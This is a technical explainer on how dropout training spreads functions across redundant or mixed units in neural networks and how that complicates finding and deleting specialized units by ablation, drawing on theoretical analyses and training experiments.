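# How dropout, redundancy and self-repair work against specialized units in neural networks

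## Units, specialization, dropout and ablation

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of small parts. Training adjusts the connections between those parts to improve the outputs. A *unit* is any part that a researcher can switch off by itself. In the simplest networks, a unit is a neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a single number. In image networks, it is usually a convolutional channel, which applies one small filter across the whole image. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it can also be an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another.

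People sometimes want to remove something from a network, such as its ability to recognize one class of image or what it learned from a particular set of documents. One approach is to find the units that carry the unwanted capability and delete them. In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), Pochinkov and Schoots deleted neurons from language models that were much more active on the data to forget than on the data to keep. *UnAct* (2026) weakens units over several rounds instead of deleting them at once. It cites a 2020 study in which Bau and colleagues deleted a small set of units from a scene classifier, and the classifier lost the ability to recognize particular classes.

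The approach works only if the search finds all the units that carry the capability and those units carry little else. Any units the search misses may be enough to sustain the capability, and removing the units it finds also removes anything else they carry.

### Specialized units, mixed units and spare units

*Specialization* is the degree to which a unit serves one function, so that deleting it harms that function and little else. A *mixed unit* takes part in several functions. Even a tiny network can contain both. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons to classify handwritten digits, then deleted the neurons of the first layer one at a time. Deleting neuron 19, a specialized unit, lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, mostly on the digit 1. Deleting neuron 12, a mixed unit, lowered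 accuracy by 44.5 points, and the network misclassified most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s.

It is tempting to skip the deletions and simply look at when a unit is active. *Selectivity* measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class or feature than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, computed it as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

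where μ_max is the unit's average activity on its favorite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. The score describes activity, and activity turned out to be a poor guide to importance: in networks that read digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. Zhou and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), objected that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to look at. Selectivity did predict reasonably well how much a deletion would hurt specific classes.

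The objection is fair, but selectivity is still not a reliable shortcut for finding the neurons that matter. *CRANE* (2026) defines a score for language models that is high only when silencing a set of neurons hurts one language much more than the others. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) notes that neurons labeled language-specific by an activity measure scored near zero on it. Researchers do find specialization in these models when they select neurons by their estimated effect on the output. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks, silencing the 0.1% of neurons estimated to matter most for each task. Silencing the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, while silencing the physical-reasoning neurons caused wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. These results are for whole groups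 of neurons, so they don't show how much any single neuron matters.

*Redundancy* means that more than one unit carries the same information or function, so the network can lose any one of them without losing that information or function. It is independent of mixing, in which one unit carries several functions, and much of the confusion about deleting units comes from treating the two as the same.

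| | Each unit carries one function | Each unit carries several functions |
|---|---|---|
| **One unit carries the function** | Deleting the unit removes the function cleanly. | Deleting the unit removes the function and damages others. |
| **Several units carry it, and any one is enough** | Deleting some of them achieves little. Deleting all of them removes the function cleanly. | Deleting some of them achieves little for the target and may still damage other functions. Deleting all of them removes the function at a high price. |

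One explanation for mixed units is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Each feature is stored as a direction across several units, meaning that the units' outputs change in fixed proportions when the feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference between them causes little error.

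Superposition spreads a feature over several units, but this does not by itself make any of them redundant. Suppose a feature at full strength produces an output of 0.6 in one unit and 0.8 in another, and the next layer reads it by multiplying those outputs by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results. The reading is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Deleting the first unit lowers it to 0.64, and deleting the second lowers it to 0.36, so either deletion weakens the feature. If the units were redundant, deleting either one would leave the reading roughly unchanged.

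### How dropout works

Dropout is a training method that switches units off at random. Hinton and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, gave the full description. The *dropout rate* p is the chance that a unit is off in a given training step, and the *keep probability* q = 1 − p is the chance that it stays on. (The 2014 formulas use the letter p for the keep probability, which regularly trips up readers.) Training then goes like this:

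1. For each training example, the method draws a random number r for every unit, which is 1 with probability q and 0 with probability p. Together these numbers form the *mask*.
2. It multiplies each unit's output y by that unit's r. The next layer receives r·y, so a unit with r = 0 contributes nothing.
3. The network produces its answer from the surviving units, and the training algorithm sends the error back through those units alone. A connection that took no part gets no correction from this example.
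4. The next example gets a fresh mask.

Each dropout mask defines a "thinned" network. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ of them (more than a million for 20 units), and they all share the same weights. Training samples any particular thinned network rarely, if at all.

The finished network runs with every unit on, so without a correction each unit would contribute more to the next layer than it did on average during training. Take a unit with output 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, trained with q = 0.5. During training it contributed 2 half of the time, or 1 on average. With dropout switched off it would contribute 2 every time. Srivastava and colleagues therefore multiply the outgoing weights by q after training, which turns 0.5 into 0.25 and brings the contribution back to 1. Current software usually divides the surviving outputs by q during training instead, so the weights need no adjustment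 afterward. Either way, one pass through the full network approximates an average over the predictions of all the thinned networks. In the 2014 experiments, dropping half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs often worked best.

Dropout was originally meant to reduce *overfitting*, not to protect networks against deletion. Large networks trained on little data tend to pick up accidents of the training examples and do badly on new ones. Hinton and colleagues attributed this partly to co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several specific other units. Random masks often remove a unit's partners, so training favors units that are useful in many different combinations. Srivastava and colleagues compared this with sexual reproduction, which keeps breaking up sets of genes and so favors genes that work well with a random set of others. They also compared it with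 conspiracies, since ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot in which fifty people must all play their parts.

Srivastava and colleagues considered whether dropout would lead a network to build in redundancy by making many copies of each unit. They called this "a poor solution", for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to overcome noise on a line. Better codes spread the message over all the symbols and need fewer extra ones. They therefore expected the units in a layer to keep doing different things. But such a code is no easier to study by ablation than a set of copies, because in both cases the message survives the loss of a symbol.

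### What ablation puts in place of a unit

In an *ablation*, a researcher replaces a unit's output with some other value and measures what changes. Zero ablation does to a finished network roughly what a dropout mask does during training, except that the weights stay as they are. In a *cumulative ablation* the researcher removes more and more units and plots performance against the number removed. Three replacement values are common:

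- Zero ablation sets the output to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the unit had on a different input, often one picked at random.

The choice between mean ablation and zero ablation matters because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Suppose a unit's output varies between 4 and 6. Later layers have adjusted to a steady contribution of about 5, and the variation around it carries the information. Mean ablation removes only the variation. Zero ablation also removes the steady 5, so the resulting damage may have little to do with the information the unit carried. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this distinction but still uses zero ablation, as a deliberately harsh test of what happens when a group of attention heads is completely off.

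*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make later layers process the input as if it were a different input, or unlike anything in the training data. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation, which means that most of the damage measured by those three methods was spoofing.

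Zero is not always the worst choice, however. In the image networks of Morcos and colleagues, mean ablation did more harm than zero ablation, and Pochinkov and Schoots defend zero, arguing that it is the default value of most neurons in their language models. The choice of value also matters more in some uses of ablation than in others. In *Through the Looking Glass*, replacing only the components that a prediction depended on gave results within seven points of each other for all three values. When everything else was replaced instead, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values.

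Networks can also recover from an ablation, through self-repair or relearning. *Self-repair* is a partial recovery of the output within the same forward pass (one run from input to output), with no change to the weights. In transformers, removing one component can activate a dormant backup, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. *Relearning* is the return of a capability through further training. Meyes and colleagues deleted a quarter of the channels in one layer of VGG-19, a large image classifier. After a single pass through the training data, the network was within one percentage point of its original top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. A test made right after the deletion includes the effects of self-repair but not of relearning, so a capability can appear lost in that test and still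 return with little further training.

### Two units, either of which is enough

Suppose an output is on whenever unit A or unit B is on, and an input turns both units on. Ablating either unit alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the output on, but ablating both turns it off. If a unit's importance is measured as the drop in output when it alone is ablated, A and B each have an importance of zero, although together they account for the whole output.

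A unit C with no connection to the output also scores zero, so ranking units by single ablations does not distinguish it from A or B. Someone who deletes the top-ranked units to remove the capability will leave A and B in place. Pruning the bottom-ranked units to make the network smaller may delete both and unexpectedly lose the capability.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this with an old puzzle about causation, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Ablating pairs solves the two-unit case. The drop for the pair is 1, the single drops add up to 0, and the difference of 1 measures the interaction. But a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the single-unit scores don't show which combinations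 to test first.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a test that takes less compute. It starts from an input that leaves the output off and copies in the "on" value of one unit. When either A or B is enough to turn the output on, copying in either one does so, and the test finds both. But if the output needs A *and* B, the test misses them, because copying in only one does nothing. Ablation finds them in that case, since ablating either one turns the output off.

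Real networks are usually less tidy than the example. In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown simultaneous causes of this strict kind in a large language model, and that contributions more often add up, so each one can still be measured. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to the example in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, where they found "or" arrangements among the connections inside GPT-2 small. Removing one connection from an arrangement had little effect, and the connections almost always came from components with the same function.

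A larger case comes from *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), on models that take both images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, a group of 21 attention heads pushes the model toward answers from stored knowledge when these conflict with the picture. Ablating the whole group flipped many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single-head ablation flipped the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Even where no single-head ablation flipped the answer, ablating individual heads still lowered the model's margin for it. The zero in the two-unit example therefore depends partly on the measurement, because counting flipped answers misses contributions that a graded score captures.

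Graded scores can also be close to zero. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Ablating the unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a standard unit of prediction error. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output, and so from every unit that carried the distinction, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The model therefore used the distinction but did not need any single unit for it.

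## Theory: why dropout spreads a function over several units

If one unit carries a function alone, the function vanishes from the output whenever dropout switches that unit off during training. The resulting errors change the weights until losing the unit matters less. Most of the theory consists of attempts to make this intuition exact, usually for networks far smaller and simpler than those people want to edit. The results broadly agree that dropout works against indispensable units, but they differ on what replaces them. In some models, units share a function equally or become near copies of each other. In others, each unit becomes a mixed unit that carries a blend of several functions.

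### The penalty that dropout adds to the loss

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, derived the effect exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit i takes a weighted sum of the inputs, v_i·x, and sends it to the outputs through a second set of weights, u_i, without bending or thresholding it on the way. Its contribution to the output is c_i = u_i(v_i·x), and the output is the sum of all the contributions. Dropout, in the version that rescales during training, multiplies each c_i by a random factor s_i, which is 1/q with probability q and 0 with probability p. The rest takes three steps:

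1. The average of s_i is q·(1/q) = 1, so on average the output is that of the full network. The average of s_i² is q·(1/q²) = 1/q, so the variance of s_i is 1/q − 1 = p/q.
2. The average squared error of a random output is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Units drop out independently, so their variances add up, and unit i adds (p/q)‖c_i‖².
3. Since c_i = u_i(v_i·x), its squared length is ‖u_i‖²(v_i·x)². For whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1, (v_i·x)² averages ‖v_i‖².

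The result is

average loss with dropout = ordinary loss + (p/q) Σ_i ‖v_i‖² ‖u_i‖²,

where ‖v_i‖ and ‖u_i‖ are the lengths (norms) of unit i's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Training with dropout therefore minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The factor p/q is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.11 at p = 0.1.

The smallest example is a network with one input and one output that must pass the input on unchanged, so the products of its incoming and outgoing weights must add up to 1. One unit with both weights equal to 1 can do this. At p = 0.5 and an input of 1, dropout makes its output either 0 or 2, which is always wrong by 1, so the added loss is 1. Two units with a weight product of 1/2 each give a total output of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which lowers the added loss to 1/2. In general, when k units share the function equally, their squared weight products add up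 to k(1/k)² = 1/k, so dropout adds a loss of (p/q)/k instead of the p/q it adds with one unit.

Each added unit reduces the penalty by less than the one before. The second unit halves it, while the eleventh lowers it only from 0.1 to 0.091. Deleting one of ten equal units lowers the output slightly, from 1 to 0.9, whereas strict redundancy would leave it unchanged. For a classifier, this drop may not matter much, because the right answer only has to score higher than the others.

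### Equal units, and what equality leaves open

Why should the shares be equal? Write a_i = ‖v_i‖‖u_i‖ for the size of unit i's share. The penalty is then p/q times the sum of the a_i², and for r units the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_i a_i² ≥ (Σ_i a_i)² / r,

with equality only when all the a_i are the same. For a given total, equal shares are cheapest. Two shares of 0.5 cost 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 cost 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

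This step is not yet a proof, because a network might be unable to equalize its units without changing what it computes. Mianjy and colleagues showed that a linear network always can. They call a network equalized when a_i is the same for every hidden unit, and they proved four things about it:

- Every linear network with one hidden layer has an equalized counterpart that computes the same function with the same number of units.
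- Every global minimum of the dropout loss is equalized.
- At a global minimum, dropout has lowered the strength of each independent direction that the network transmits by the same amount, and has removed the directions too weak to survive the subtraction.
- In an autoencoder with tied weights (a network that uses the same weights to encode and to decode), every local minimum is equalized too, however low the dropout rate.

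Rotating the hidden layer produces the equalized network, but it also mixes the functions that each unit carries. Suppose a network with two hidden units multiplies one input by 4 and another by 1. With one unit for each input, the shares are 4 and 1, and the penalty is (p/q)(4² + 1²) = 17p/q. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees leaves the output unchanged but gives both units a share of 2.5, which lowers the penalty to 12.5p/q. Before the rotation, removing one unit would delete the first function and leave the second intact. Afterward, each unit carries half of both functions, so removing either one halves both and makes each input leak into the other's output. In this example, dropout has increased both the number of units per function and the number of functions per unit.

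But this mixing depends on the number of units. If five units do the same task, four can handle the first input and one the second, each with a share of 1. That network is equalized without any mixed units, and no five-unit network that computes the same function has a lower penalty. Equalization therefore does not guarantee that every function has a backup, since the weaker function here is in a single unit that anyone could find and delete.

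The third result implies that dropout can remove a function altogether. For two hidden units and targets of 4 and 1, the formula of Mianjy and colleagues gives strengths of 3.75 and 0.75 at p = 0.1. At p = 0.5 it gives 2.67 and 0, so the network loses the weaker function and both units carry the stronger one.

Simulations were consistent with the theorems. In linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences between the units' shares shrank toward zero during training, and shrank faster at higher dropout rates. These results apply only to linear networks with whitened inputs and targets that are an exact linear function of the input. The result about local minima is proved only for the tied-weight autoencoder. For the general linear network, the theorems describe the best solution but do not show that training reaches it.

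### How many copies are enough

Splitting the function further keeps reducing the penalty, but by less each time. The calculation is different when any one copy of a function is enough, as with units A and B in the earlier example. The function is then lost only in training steps where every copy drops out at once, which happens with probability p^k for k copies.

| Dropout rate p | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 6 copies | 7 copies | Copies needed for at most 1% |
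|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.006% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 2 |

The 1% threshold is arbitrary, but the number of copies depends on it only weakly. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raises the number from 7 to 20 at p = 0.5, and from 2 to 6 at p = 0.1. If this is right, a network trained with dropout should hold a modest number of copies, and more of them at higher dropout rates. Ablation can test this prediction.

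The right calculation depends on how the next layer uses the units. If it adds their outputs and the sum must be exact, seven equal units at p = 0.5 still leave a penalty of 1/7, so the sum typically fluctuates by 38% of its value. If its response depends only on whether any of the seven is on, seven are plenty. Real networks probably use units in both ways, and in many ways in between. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that, in a network with few units to spare, each copy takes the place of something else the network could have learned.

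### Nonlinear networks and condensation

Much of the derivation also holds for nonlinear networks. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, considered networks with any number of nonlinear layers, a single output and squared error, with dropout only on the last hidden layer. The output is still a sum of the contributions of that layer's units, so the first two steps are unchanged. The penalty becomes p/(2q) times the sum of the units' squared contributions, averaged over the training examples. It no longer reduces to a formula in the weights alone, because a unit's contribution now depends on the input in a complicated way.

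To test whether this penalty accounts for what dropout does, Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Some networks used dropout, and others had the penalty added to the loss instead. At a small learning rate, both kinds reached similar accuracy on new images, above 88%, at every dropout rate they tried. Networks with neither reached 79%.

The penalty also affects which inputs each unit responds to. Suppose two units must together produce an output of 2 on each of two training examples. They could specialize, with one unit producing 2 on the first example and 0 on the second, and the other doing the reverse. The squared contributions then add up to 4 + 4 = 8. If both units produce 1 on both examples, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Both arrangements fit the data perfectly, but the penalty is half as large when the two units are identical.

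Zhang and Xu use *condensation* for the general phenomenon in which the incoming weight vectors of many units come to point in a few shared directions. Units that share a direction respond to the same feature and differ only in strength, so a condensed network of 1,000 units may compute no more than a network of ten. The theorem behind this covers only networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it), a single number as input, and training data that the network already fits perfectly. The output of such a network, plotted against its input, is a line made of straight pieces, and each unit contributes one bend.

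Zhang and Xu proved that in two situations a tiny change of the weights lowers the penalty while keeping the perfect fit. In the first, the line switches between curving upward and curving downward more often than the data require. In the second, two units that face the same way bend at different places between the same two neighboring data points, excluding the gaps at either end of the data. A network at a minimum of the penalty can therefore have neither, so units that could share a bend do so.

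The experiments go further than the theorem. Zhang and Xu started networks of 1,000 units from initial weights at which ordinary training barely turns the weight vectors. Without dropout, the vectors ended close to where they had begun, but with it they gathered in a few directions. Training on random batches of two examples, which also adds noise, did not clearly produce this condensation, so noise in general doesn't seem to be enough. The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, where dropout lowered the number of distinct directions relative to the number of units. There are exceptions. For example, Zhang and Xu mention that a network trained with dropout on a single data point does not condense.

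In a condensed network, several units carry each feature. Those features may be simple or mixed, so we can infer little from condensation about how many functions a single unit carries.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to very wide networks. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer of n units, each contributing a share of 1/n to the output, as n grows without limit. The penalty then has a weight of p/(qn), which is only 0.001 for 1,000 units at p = 0.5. The penalty persists as n grows only if the keep probability q is low enough that the average number of active units, nq, stays bounded, and the learning rate is of order 1/n or smaller, which Chizat and colleagues consider impractical. At larger learning rates, the effects of the random masks on the output average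 out, and dropout acts as if training had computed the corrections for the full network and applied them to a random subset of its units.

The scalar example suggests why the penalty fades. When 1,000 units already share a function, spreading it further barely reduces the penalty. The result therefore doesn't imply that units in wide networks specialize, but it makes the penalty a poor explanation for how they end up arranged. It also limits how far one can generalize from Zhang and Xu's experiments, many of which used a learning rate of 0.001. The mathematics covers only smooth, bounded units trained on squared error, with corrections computed on the whole training set at every step.

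### When units never specialize

The results about the penalty mostly concern where training ends up. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) uses a method from statistical physics to follow the whole course of training. A *student* network with K hidden units learns from the answers of a *teacher* network, which has M hidden units and fixed weights. The answers can include random errors, called label noise, with standard deviation σ. Each input is a list of N random numbers. Every hidden unit applies an S-shaped function, the error function, to its weighted sum, and the network's output is the sum of its hidden units' outputs because all the outgoing weights stay at 1. Training is online, meaning that each step uses a new example.

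The setup has an advantage that real networks lack, which is that the functions to be learned are known in advance. They are the teacher's units, so the question of whether a student unit specializes has an exact answer. Mori and Mignacco measure it with three kinds of overlap between weight vectors:

- R_in = w_i·w*_n / N compares student unit i with teacher unit n.
- Q_ik = w_i·w_k / N compares two student units, and for i = k gives the squared length of one.
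- T_nm = w*_n·w*_m / N compares two teacher units. In most of the analysis it is 1 for a unit with itself and 0 for two different units.

When N is large, these few numbers follow fixed equations and determine the student's error, so there is no need to track individual weights. Simulations with N = 50,000 closely matched the equations.

Training passes through a *plateau*, a long stretch in which the error barely falls. On the plateau, every student unit resembles every teacher unit equally. With two units in each network, no dropout and a small learning rate, all four student-teacher overlaps equal 1/√6, or about 0.41. In a fully specialized student, two of them would be 1 and the other two 0. Each student unit points along the sum of the teacher's units, so the student's units are redundant copies of each other, and each is mixed, carrying every function.

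Without dropout, the plateau is unstable. Small differences between the student's units grow until each unit aligns mainly with one teacher unit. If the student has more units than the teacher, the extra ones typically become inactive. Dropout can prevent the units from specializing in this way. Mori and Mignacco analyzed the plateau's stability and found a critical keep probability, which depends on M. Above it, small deviations from the plateau grow and the units specialize, though imperfectly: each aligns more with one teacher unit than with the others. Below it, the deviations die away and the units never specialize, however long training lasts.

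Based on the equations, dropout may spread a function over several units because it weakens the influence that makes a division of labor possible. A student unit's weights are pulled toward the teacher's units whenever the student unit is on, so this pull carries a factor of q, the keep probability. The weights are also steered away from what a second student unit already supplies, but only when both units are on. This steering carries a factor of q², so its strength relative to the pull is q. At a low keep probability, a unit often trains while the others are off, on an error that includes everything they would have supplied.

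The critical value holds when the student and the teacher have equal widths (K = M), the learning rate is close to zero, training is online, and the outgoing weights stay fixed. Mori and Mignacco confirmed the calculated boundary by solving the full equations at a learning rate of 0.01 without label noise. They note that more complex patterns of specialization can arise when the outgoing weights are also trained.

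The type of unit may matter too. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) compares S-shaped units with ReLU units in a similar student-teacher setup without dropout. S-shaped units specialize abruptly and can stay in a suboptimal state for a long time. ReLU units appear to specialize gradually, with specialization growing as the square root of the distance past the critical point. This analysis describes a network in equilibrium rather than during training, so the two results don't conflict. Still, the critical keep probability for S-shaped units may not carry over to the ReLU-like units common in practice.

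With enough label noise, an unspecialized network performs better than a specialized one. Mori and Mignacco compared keep probabilities (q) in a student with two units and a teacher with one. The student specializes when one of its units takes over the whole job and the other becomes inactive. In an unspecialized student, both units do the same job. With little label noise (σ = 0.1), training with little or no dropout gave the lowest error both before and after specialization. With heavy noise (σ = 1), a student trained at q = 0.96 specialized but still made larger errors than an unspecialized one trained at q = 0.7. At σ = 0.7, the best keep probability depended on the length of training, with lower values better before specialization and higher values better after it.

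### The same signal with different noise

Mori and Mignacco also report that dropout makes the student's units more independent. This seems to contradict the claim that dropout makes units share a function, but the two statements are about different parts of the weights. With a single teacher unit w*, each student unit's weights split into two pieces:

w_i = R_i w* + noise_i.

The first piece is the signal, which points along the teacher's weights. The second is noise, which is perpendicular to the signal and comes from the randomness of the inputs, labels and starting weights. Both student units acquire the signal, with or without dropout. Without dropout, they also acquire nearly the same noise because they train on the same examples at the same time. With dropout, each unit trains alone some of the time, so their noise diverges.

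The effect is easy to see at the start of training. If the student's weights begin at zero, the squared length of each unit first grows in proportion to q, and the overlap between two units grows in proportion to q². Their correlation is the overlap divided by the squared length, or q. At this point, nearly all of the correlation comes from noise. The units' noise is identical without dropout, but has a correlation of 0.68 when q = 0.68.

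The gain comes from averaging. Two thermometers measuring the same temperature give a better average when their errors are independent than when they are identical. If the noise in each of two units has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is c, the noise in their average has a variance of (1 + c)/2, which is 1 for perfectly correlated noise and 1/2 for independent noise. In a run with two student units, one teacher unit and σ = 0.3, Mori and Mignacco found that training at q = 0.68 greatly reduced the correlation of the noise and gave a lower error than training without dropout. Dropout also weakened each unit's alignment with the teacher, because each unit received fewer updates, but the reduction in shared noise outweighed this effect.

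If someone removes one of the two units to delete the function, the other still carries the same signal, so the function survives in a noisier form. Similarity between units is therefore a misleading measure of redundancy. Early in this model's training, dropout lowers the similarity of the two units' weights, and a researcher who looked only at similarity might wrongly conclude that dropout had made them less redundant.

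The benefit also depends on the other settings. Mori and Mignacco found that in the earliest phase of training, the best keep probability is 1 if the learning rate is tuned at the same time, so dropout is unnecessary. In a follow-up, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) let the keep probability change during training and calculated the best schedule for the student with two units and the teacher with one. The schedule begins without dropout, while both units are quickly aligning with the teacher, and lowers the keep probability once that alignment levels off. With noisier labels, the first phase is shorter and the keep probability falls more steeply. In this model, the units learn the shared signal fastest without dropout, and dropout helps later by separating their noise.

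### Error-correcting codes

Srivastava and colleagues expected networks to find a solution that needs fewer units than copying. Suppose a layer must pass on two numbers, a and b, even if it loses any one of its units. Copying each number takes four units. Three are enough if they carry a, b and a + b, because the next layer can recover a missing number by subtraction, as long as it can tell which unit is missing. In this design, however, the third unit carries information about both numbers.

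The idea is much older than dropout. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* (1992), Judd and Munro trained networks whose hidden units misfired at random, sending out their value with the wrong sign. The networks had to turn on the one output that matched the active input, so the pattern of hidden activity for each input served as its codeword. Networks trained with more frequent misfires coped better with misfires afterward. Their codewords were also farther apart, which helps keep codewords distinguishable after a few errors. In networks with 16 inputs and 30 hidden units, both the average and the smallest distance between codewords grew with the misfire rate, almost up to a rate of one half.

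Judd and Munro also trained a network with four inputs and six hidden units, in two groups of three, and let one unit in each group misfire at a time. The three units in each group learned to take the same value, so each group stored one binary digit three times. Correcting a wrong sign takes three copies, because the next layer has to take a majority vote. Two copies would be enough to recover a missing value. The network needed a small extra layer that never misfired to decode the digits, because a single layer of weights cannot do so.

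Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, applied the same reasoning to dropout and calculated how much information can get through. Let C be a layer's capacity without dropout, the most information it can transmit. If the network packs its information densely, with no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction p of what reaches it, and capacity falls to about C(1 − p)^N after N such layers. If the network uses an error-correcting code and restores the message at each layer, capacity remains about C(1 − p) at any depth. For ten layers at p = 0.5, capacity is 0.1% of C without redundancy and 50% with it. At p = 0.1, it is 35% without redundancy and 90% with it. The pressure toward redundancy therefore grows with the dropout rate and also with depth, an effect that the results for a single hidden layer could not show.

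The calculation assumes that the units can carry independent information and that dropout acts on each one independently. It also assumes that each unit has high numerical precision, so that the code can reserve zero to mark a dropped unit. ReLU units don't fit this assumption well because they often output zero even when they haven't been dropped. The result gives the capacity of the best possible code and does not show that training will find it. A network whose task needs only a little of its capacity could manage with simple copies.

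Marshall and Kirchner conclude that dropout discourages units that each carry one feature. This is true when each feature has only one unit, but not in general, because Judd and Munro's threefold code is robust without mixing features within a unit. Mixing achieves robustness with fewer units, so one would expect more of it in networks that are short of units.

Marshall and Kirchner also looked for signs of error-correcting codes in trained networks. They trained a very deep network to pass its input through dropout layers, and the information did not decay exponentially with depth, which it would have done without error correction. They then trained image autoencoders at several dropout rates and measured how the activity in each layer varied. If two units are exact copies, they vary along one direction instead of two, so in a redundant layer a few directions account for most of the variation.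 Higher dropout rates generally produced this pattern. At high rates, activity in the later layers varied strongly along one group of directions and much less along the rest, with a fairly sudden drop between them, roughly as expected from an error-correcting code. The drop was less sharp than in a simple linear code, and they did not try to identify the code.

This evidence comes only from the units' activity. Dropout can also make a network discard its weaker functions, as in the linear model of Mianjy and colleagues, and the activity of a layer that carries less information would vary along fewer directions too. Distinguishing redundancy from lost information requires deleting units and measuring what the network can still do.

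## Training experiments: networks with and without dropout, compared by ablation

The direct way to test the theory is to train two networks that differ only in dropout, delete units from both and compare the damage. Researchers have done this mostly with small image classifiers, and more recently with transformers. Dropout usually makes a network harder to damage, but it often gives little protection against kinds of damage that it didn't impose during training.

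### One neuron out of five

In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks, with three hidden layers of five neurons each, to classify handwritten digits. They trained some normally and others with a form of dropout that silenced exactly one randomly chosen neuron in one hidden layer on each forward pass, so each neuron in that layer was off a fifth of the time. Test accuracy was about 95.5% either way. When a single neuron was set to zero, the ordinary networks lost between 2.8% and 16.9% of their accuracy on average, depending on the layer. In the layers trained with dropout, the loss was less than 0.3%.

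The two kinds of network were equally accurate, so lost information can't explain the difference. The dropout layers still carried the information the task required, and almost any four of their neurons were enough to supply it. Each neuron could take eight values, so four neurons have 4,096 possible patterns, more than enough to distinguish the task's ten digits.

Dropout removed one neuron at a time during training, and the ablation test did the same, so we can't tell from the result what would happen if two neurons failed together.

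### Robust up to the dropout rate

Morcos and colleagues predicted that a network trained with dropout would survive losing about the same fraction of units that dropout had removed during training, and would start to fail beyond that. They reasoned that training might reward only as many copies as the dropout rate makes necessary.

They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units each and dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels. Others learned labels that the researchers had shuffled at random, which a network can only memorize. After 5,000 passes through the data, they set more and more units to zero in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. (Accuracy on new images would be useless here, because nobody can predict a random label.)

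All the networks lost very little accuracy until the fraction of deleted units reached the dropout rate. Soon after that, the random-label networks began to fail, as predicted. The true-label networks held up much better, and the dropout rate hardly affected them.

The random-label result fits the idea that a function needs a minimum number of copies. By the 1% threshold used earlier, that minimum is two copies at p = 0.1 and four at p = 0.3. Deleting a random half of the units removes both copies 25% of the time in the first case, but all four only 6% of the time in the second. A higher dropout rate should therefore postpone the failure, as it did for random labels.

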